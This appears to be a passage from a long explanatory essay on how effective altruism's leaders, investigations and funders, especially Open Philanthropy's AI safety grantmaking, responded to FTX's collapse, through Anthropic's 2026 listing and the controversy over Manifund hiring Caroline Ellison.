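Ardenlk, a commenter, worried that people might apply the term "bad actor" to anyone with utilitarian sympathies, or so strictly that it missed people capable of great harm. Karnofsky replied that he meant anyone likely to harm those around them in the ordinary sense, or to "pollute the commons" by having an outsized effect on the community without consulting it. He granted that the warning signs are debatable. Bankman-Fried clearly fits this definition in hindsight, but the definition is much less help in advance, since people disagreed in 2018 about whether he was likely to cause harm. Karnofsky thought that he had underestimated how much damage a few bad actors can do, and that Open Philanthropy might therefore become more conservative about whom it funds and associates with.

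Karnofsky wrote that before the collapse he had been moving towards the view that Open Philanthropy should be quicker to trust its intuitions, and people who seemed to share its values. This was partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding with that attitude, and partly because he saw few immediate bad results from the Future Fund's regranting programme, which gave selected people budgets to award grants on their own judgement. Some of it was probably "peer pressure." So Bankman-Fried's apparent success had loosened the standards of the movement's other big funder, even though the two had no formal relationship. Karnofsky now leaned back towards caution and towards the style of his co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, who gave more weight to vague misgivings. But he called this a fairly moderate change, and still favoured moving faster than he had about five years earlier.

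He had also lost faith in effective altruism as a brand for the wider public. He thought it combined very different things, such as global health and catastrophic risk, in a way that made sense to him but confused many others, and that it seemed self-righteous and "punchable." He wanted to keep the name for people like himself who enjoy asking which problem matters most. For everyone else, he thought it was probably better to build communities around particular causes, such as AI risk or animal welfare. Ulrik Horn, a reader whose skills could be useful in several causes, replied that he would then have to follow perhaps ten communities to find work, instead of the one that now served him well.

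The last item drew the most resistance. Karnofsky thought funders should value community building less than before, if only because one of its biggest apparent successes had turned out to be harmful. By community building he meant work that draws people into the movement and helps them get more involved. He thought the same worry applied to building communities around single causes, which slightly weakens his advice about the brand.

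Severin, who coordinated the movement's Berlin group, drew the opposite lesson. He thought funders had taught organisers to neglect accountability and the health of their groups by rewarding them for recruiting talent and raising money. If less money were available, he argued, organisers would compete harder on the same measures. Newcomers would also depend more on informal networks and have to impress the right people at the right parties, which makes abuse of power easier. He wanted fewer short-term volunteers and more trained professionals, with local contacts for complaints and boards to oversee the larger groups. He disclosed that he was trying to raise money to make his own role paid.

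James Herbert, who also worked as a community builder and said this might bias him, questioned whether the example fitted. He had always seen Bankman-Fried as a success for earning to give, billionaire philanthropy and risk-taking, with only a weak link to community building. The history supports Karnofsky, because MacAskill had recruited Bankman-Fried as a student and Alameda had drawn most of its early staff from the movement. Without the community, Alameda would probably not have existed, or would at least have been much smaller. Severin's objection is harder to answer, because one disaster shows that recruiting people can do great harm but not whether less recruitment or better supervision would prevent the next one. Karnofsky himself wanted more data before putting a number on the change.

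### Whether he should have spoken in November

Karnofsky didn't need months of reflection to mention the complaints he had heard in 2018, unlike most of what he wrote in the March comment. His statement on 10 November that he had "no special insight" fairly described what he knew about FTX's finances, but many readers must have taken it to mean that he knew nothing unusual about Bankman-Fried. Eight days later he listed "What warning signs were there?" among the questions he wanted to postpone, although he had personally received some of the warnings.

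One reasonable defence is that Karnofsky may have heard much of it in confidence, from people with good reason to stay out of the story. TIME's own sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers or did not want to be drawn into a criminal case. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2023), described this problem in *A personal reflection on SBF*. He wrote up his dealings with Bankman-Fried for publication in the first half of November, but shelved the account when he realised how much of it was second-hand and confidential. He released it on 7 February, two weeks after Karnofsky had spoken, with some details blurred and after Rob Bensinger urged him to. Also, by November a vague story about 2018 could no longer save any customer's money, and the wrong wording might have brought former Alameda staff into the news.

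This justifies leaving out names and details, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave out everything. Karnofsky could have written that he had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018, looked into them a little and taken no public action. That would have exposed only Karnofsky. Readers were asking whether any leaders had known of the complaints, and they would have learned nine weeks sooner that at least one had. The delay probably did little damage, though partly because other leaders stayed quiet for much longer.

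### The silence of other leaders and the investigations

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. Effective Ventures was the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. Both men sat on its boards but had stepped back from its decisions about FTX in the first week of the crisis.

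Members found the silence hard. One welcomed Karnofsky's comments in March 2023 as a first step and asked MacAskill and Beckstead to comment too. This reader saw no legal need for the two to wait. The reader had lost much of their confidence in the movement's ability to manage the risk of serious harm, was drifting away from it, and knew others who were too.

Halperin (2023), who had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried, led the investigation for the law firm Mintz. His team held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents, and finished in September 2023. That December, Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the criminal fraud. Halperin confirmed the next day that the announcement was accurate. Effective Ventures published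 no further details, saying that doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privileges. It also repaid the FTX estate $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and announced that its projects would become independent organisations.

The finding is reassuring about whether anyone knew of the fraud, but few informed critics were asking that. TIME's sources had never claimed that anyone in the movement knew. They claimed that leaders had heard Bankman-Fried was dishonest and kept promoting him, which the announcement does not address. The investigation also covered Effective Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, so it neither confirmed nor corrected Karnofsky's account.

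Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission (2024), investigated Effective Ventures separately. It found no improper conduct by the trustees and was satisfied that they had protected the FTX money they held. But two trustees had connections with the FTX Foundation, and it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. The charity had no formal process for trustees to identify conflicts of interest. Both trustees resigned, and the charity tightened its rules during the inquiry.

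Bensinger (2024), in *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, asked that April whether anyone was being paid to find out how the movement had handled Bankman-Fried and what it should do differently, and nobody was. He wanted an account of what had happened rather than a show of guilt, and pointed out that huge numbers of people with money at stake had also missed the fraud. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in 2023 partly over the same question, wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024) that the Mintz investigation was narrow and mainly about the charity's legal exposure.

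Someone involved in the movement's early response told Bensinger that leaders had been short of time and had run into logistical obstacles, and that protecting reputations had little to do with it. A commenter guessed that a proper inquiry would take one person perhaps a year and 100 interviews, that nobody thought it was their job, and that whoever did it would have to criticise powerful people. The commenter's explanation seems more complete, since a shortage of time in early 2023 can't explain inaction a year later.

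By then MacAskill had started to speak publicly, including on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said he had heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, but TIME's sources said people had warned him before the confrontation.

On 24 July 2024, a long post on the EA Forum set out such discrepancies and called for an independent investigation with public results. It cited a New Yorker report that in July 2022, four months before the collapse, someone had warned a private Slack group of EA leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A member of the group recalled "surprisingly little engagement." MacAskill did not recall seeing the message, and no leader had publicly explained what the group did about it. The post's author thought it incredibly unlikely that any leader had known of the fraud, held Open Philanthropy to a lower standard than the Centre for Effective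 Altruism, where Bankman-Fried had been on the board, and praised Karnofsky for admitting fairly early that there had been red flags.

One commenter described a simpler failure, in which no organisation in the movement had considered it its job to investigate a major donor. Open Philanthropy thought others should do it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism depended on FTX's money. The same commenter suspected that leaders had little interest in an inquiry because they saw no great mystery and did not expect a repeat. It was also unclear who else would pay for one, since Open Philanthropy by then supplied most of the movement's funding.

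That October, Effective Ventures published a longer account of its reforms, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The charity said the account was not a complete answer to what people had learned from FTX.

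## AI safety funding and effective altruism's reputation after the collapse

The collapse affected grantees long before any inquiry published its findings. By June 2022 the Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to ABI (2023), and about $20 million of its grants had gone to AI safety. By August the AI safety total had reached about $32 million, based on the fund's published list of grants, but that list includes promises as well as payments, so the fund probably paid out less. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a similar figure of $30 million earmarked for the field.

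The awards included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research tool called Elicit, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University and $1.25 million for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In about six months, the Future Fund had promised around 70% of the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent on AI safety in all of 2023.

### Getting the money back

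Bankruptcy law lets the estate of a failed company reclaim some of the payments the company made before it failed, including gifts, to repay its creditors. Some grantees acted before the estate asked for money back. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the non-profit ARC wrote that its grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the money aside. It returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

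Among larger recipients, Effective Ventures gave back the $26.8 million described earlier, and Stanford University said it would return its gifts of about $5.5 million, which Fortune (2023) reports went largely to pandemic work. The estate also went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

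The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing anyone, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. They had concluded that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, though many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters. Independent researchers with small grants therefore spent two years unsure whether they could keep the money, until the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* states that grantees should be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline.

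At least one dispute continued. The estate sued Manifold Markets, a forecasting company, for $508,000 in 2024 and added the company's charitable offshoot, Manifund, to the case in July 2025. The estate now claims at least $1,508,000, according to Piancey (2026) in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*.

### The pause and the new funding bar

On 10 November 2022, Karnofsky announced a partial pause on Open Philanthropy's new longtermist commitments. Open Philanthropy would still honour existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption at its core grantees and make some urgent grants, especially small ones that seemed very likely to pass any new standard. Applications stayed open, but most applicants had to wait. Karnofsky hoped to know more within a month or so.

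Some readers of that statement wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more in the coming year. One argued that each extra dollar should now achieve unusually much, because the people and project ideas had not changed. This reader suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those. Another replied that FTX's support was not evidence that a project was good, and preferred three-month exit grants for the weaker ones. Open Philanthropy later opened a programme for affected grantees and compared their applications with its other options.

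The pause ended in late December, after about seven weeks. Karnofsky (2023) announced this on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and explained how his team had arrived at a new funding bar, the expected value for money that a grant must reach.

Team leads first ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged their lists. Of any two grants, they gave the higher rank to the one they would make if they could make only one. They based these choices on rough estimates of impact and on grantmakers' intuitions. The list also included some grants by FTX-linked funders, and large grants sometimes appeared in parts, because a project's first million dollars may do far more good than its second.

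Karnofsky then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money were to last 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a real return r and the funder spends a fixed share s of the starting sum every year, the money lasts T years when

s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)).

With a 5% return, a $1 billion fund could spend about 8% of its starting value ($80 million) a year for 20 years, or about 5.5% ($55 million) a year for 50 years. The choice between 20 and 50 years therefore mattered less than it might seem, because at 5.5% most of the spending comes out of investment returns, and below 5% the money never runs out.

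Finally, he divided the ranked list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with the affordable annual budget. Open Philanthropy would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and would fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate and created no expectation of permanent support.

About 40% of the dollars in the previous 18 months' longtermist grantmaking would have reached tier 4 and passed outright. About another 30% would have reached only tier 5 and passed under conditions, and the remaining 30% would have failed. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify. He added that the other 45% had not been bad grants and would fall short only because the bar had risen.

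He also expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. He expected to discontinue more grants than usual, but to give recipients time to plan. An organisation could therefore lose its grant in 2023 even if the field received more money.

The bar depended on a budget because Karnofsky had temporarily given up on a purer method. In theory, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, then make any grant that beats the worst one it would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never found the results convincing enough to override informal judgement. Under the chosen policy, spending could roughly double before reaching a rate that would exhaust the capital in 20 years. That implies spending only about 4% a year at the start, a rate at which the money would never have run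 out. Open Philanthropy was not short of cash in early 2023, and was mostly saving money for better opportunities later.

Outsiders could not apply the bar, since it was defined by comparison with grants that only staff knew well. One reader, connected with a group that helps people start charities, asked for the full tier list. This reader argued that GiveWell was much more open about its standards, and that founders hesitate to start a project if they can't tell whether it would qualify. Others worried that people would treat a quick ranking of grants as a ranking of organisations. People from two grantees, Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, volunteered to have their own tiers published. A representative of a third, the Atlas Fellowship, also volunteered but then had second thoughts, fearing that readers would misinterpret the numbers. The proposal to tell each grantee its tier privately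 seems the best of these, because it would have helped grantees plan with little risk of embarrassment.

### How much of this was due to FTX

Karnofsky had said from the beginning that FTX was only one reason for a higher bar. Stock markets had fallen, and so had the Meta shares that made up part of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune. The longtermist community was also growing, and Open Philanthropy's spending had been rising with it.

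Open Philanthropy's global health grantmaking gives a rough idea of what would have happened without FTX's collapse, because FTX had mostly funded longtermist work. Berger (2024) reports in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that available assets fell by about half during 2022, and that this and other factors led him to roughly double the bar for global health grants. In mid-2022, before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had already cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million, as Berger explains in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Longtermist applicants would therefore probably have faced a higher bar even if FTX had survived.

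FTX still made a large difference, mainly because of what Open Philanthropy had expected from it. Staff had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars, which Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. FTX's collapse cut their estimate of all future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there, so if expected spending halves, the next dollar does about twice as much good. By this reasoning, the collapse more than doubled the value of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist dollars, even though the grants actually lost were tiny compared with the predicted billions.

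This gave Open Philanthropy reason both to spend more and to be choosier. After a review, it kept the higher bar and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough projects that met the bar. Berger estimated that the set of such projects had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. He also wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some FTX-era funding, so the higher bar was partly a reaction to Bankman-Fried's style of funding as well as to the loss of his money.

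### Funding from 2023 to 2026

The planned growth took time, and Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks hardly increased in 2023. Berger blamed slow hiring for some of the missed opportunities. Grantmaking in those areas had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled. By March 2024 the organisation had recovered half of its 2022 investment losses.

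*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111.2 million in 2024 grants from the field's main funders. This includes about $10 million each from a US National Science Foundation programme and from OpenAI, so some of the money now came from outside the EA movement. The $32 million that the Future Fund had promised by August 2022 would be more than a quarter of the 2024 total.

By 2025 a single organisation could raise almost as much. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won over $30 million in commitments that year, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances. Many Future Fund grantees could not survive the loss of one backer, but a group with several large backers can.

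### FTX's Anthropic shares and the stock market listing

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was a $500 million investment in Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to help repay customers. A sale that March was worth more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025), and the estate received about $1.3 billion in all, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026).

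The larger number in that headline comes from multiplying FTX's 7.84% stake by a $1.5 trillion valuation. This ignores the shares Anthropic has issued since 2024, which reduced each earlier holder's percentage. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives a much lower figure for what the buyers stood to gain. By either figure, the buyers did extraordinarily well. The estate could not have known this in 2024, and its job was to repay creditors rather than bet money it owed them on an AI company.

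Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, in the largest stock market listing on record. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion since 2014. One of the co-founders is Karnofsky's wife, a conflict of interest he has disclosed.

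A separate estimate by TechCrunch, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, breaks down, has three parts:

- $80 billion in shares for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is to receive 5% of the company.
- $23 billion in pledges by employees.
- $53 billion in shares with which Anthropic would match employees' gifts. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats this matching as a cost to the company's other owners.

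The founders' $112 billion pledge would be in addition to these amounts, since each is too small to include it. But hardly any of the money has reached a charity yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders' pledges will take much longer to turn into grants.

Nobody knows how much money will go to causes associated with effective altruism. Pollard reports that observers expect some of the biggest increases at EA-linked non-profits, and that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected more money for such work. But at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children.

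These hopes also depend heavily on one share price. The stock closed its first day at $97.17 and fell 13% the next day. That cut the value of the shares promised to the Public Benefit Fund by almost $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has ever directed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. The Anthropic money will test this, since hundreds of separate donors may all own the same stock. AI safety groups face a further difficulty, because they would be taking money from people whose wealth depends on a company they are supposed to scrutinise.

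### The movement's reputation

Open Philanthropy had started to treat reputation as a practical problem well before the listing. Its clearest regret was helping Effective Ventures buy Wytham Abbey, a grand building in Oxford, as an events venue. The proposal came when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. Berger had not objected because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. In 2024 he wrote that he had been wrong, since the "effective altruist castle" became a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt people who had nothing to do with it. Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the building.

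Berger also planned to distance Open Philanthropy somewhat from effective altruism, because the organisation could not control the movement or its name and did not want to. This went further than Karnofsky's doubts about the brand, because it was a plan for the year from the movement's biggest funder. Open Philanthropy had already renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023, though the reason it gave was that AI and pandemics are not only long-term dangers.

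By late 2026 Pollard judged that Bankman-Fried had damaged the movement's reputation but that its ideas were rebounding in the technology circles that stood to gain from AI listings. This is a reporter's impression of a small and unusual group, so it is a poor guide to wider public opinion, which Geoffrey Miller had wanted to measure through market research.

### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

In September 2026 a hire at Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety and other projects, showed how quickly FTX could still divide the movement. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, announced that he had hired Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda, who had received a two-year prison sentence for her part in the fraud. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) explains the decision. Ellison had already worked there for two months under the pseudonym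 "Carol", first on a trial basis and then full time from 10 August.

Chen wrote that he believed in redemption, that Ellison had admitted her faults and served her time, and that she was good at the work. She had built a tool that found several misrecorded transactions, in the five to six figures. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given Manifold seed money and paid for the conference where he met his wife. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

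The response was mostly hostile. Commenter Cate Hall called the decision "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to harm other EA organisations. Another commenter thought Chen's reasons were largely personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that Ellison had not done the work needed to regain the community's trust. Toon (2026) reports in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that the Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform for the foreseeable future, for example by refusing it recruiting booths at events. Chen admitted that this might be the end of Manifund.

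Chen's case for a second chance is reasonable, and someone who has served a sentence has to work somewhere. The pseudonym is much harder to defend. Chen called it a "minor deception" and said that working with well-known people this way was fairly common. But Manifund handles other people's money and the FTX estate was suing it, so its donors had an obvious interest in knowing that a former head of Alameda was working on its systems. Many of them might have objected less if they had heard about the hire in July.

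### Commentary around the listing

People still remembered the Ellison affair when Anthropic went public. Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Ellison and Bankman-Fried, the same day. Several opinion writers cited FTX to argue that the effective altruism movement should not be trusted with a second fortune.

Shultz's (2026) opinion piece for the newsletter Hard Reset, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that Bankman-Fried demonstrated how the movement helps some technology figures rationalise "their hubris and selfishness." Shultz also finds the Amodeis' efforts to distance themselves from effective altruism unconvincing. Dario has said that he doesn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he is sympathetic to much of it, and Daniela has called the term outdated. Shultz points to Dario's involvement with GiveWell from 2008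 and to Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky. These ties show that Anthropic's founders came out of the same circles as the movement, but not that they will behave like Bankman-Fried, whose crime was taking customers' money.

The philosopher Kathleen Stock makes a more serious argument in her column *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026). People who judge actions only by their results, she argues, can easily persuade themselves that what benefits them, especially financially, is also good for the world. Karnofsky had worried about something similar before FTX collapsed. The argument applies especially to people who believe they are making a dangerous technology safer by getting rich from building it. A binding pledge to give the money away only partly answers it, because the donors still choose the causes and keep the influence.

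Scharpf (2026) writes in a Fortune commentary, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, that Bankman-Fried used the movement to justify a fraudulent empire, and that development economists had worked out how to compare anti-poverty programmes long before effective altruists took up the idea. She is right about the economists, and early EA charity evaluators relied heavily on their trials. But that point is mainly a complaint about who gets the credit, and it gives donors no reason to stop funding the programmes the trials support.

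Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), another opinion piece, mentions the uproar over Ellison and argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. That description is more accurate for spending on community building and much of AI safety than for the movement's other spending. Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to global health and wellbeing, a category that also includes animal welfare. Its two largest grants up to early 2024 paid for malaria prevention and vitamin A supplements.

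Defenders mostly answered by pointing to what the new money could do. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many of these donors, told Pollard that the listing was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. People made similar arguments about Bankman-Fried's billions in early 2022. Singer's argument is a good reason to want the pledges kept, but it doesn't resolve critics' concern about who will check the donors.
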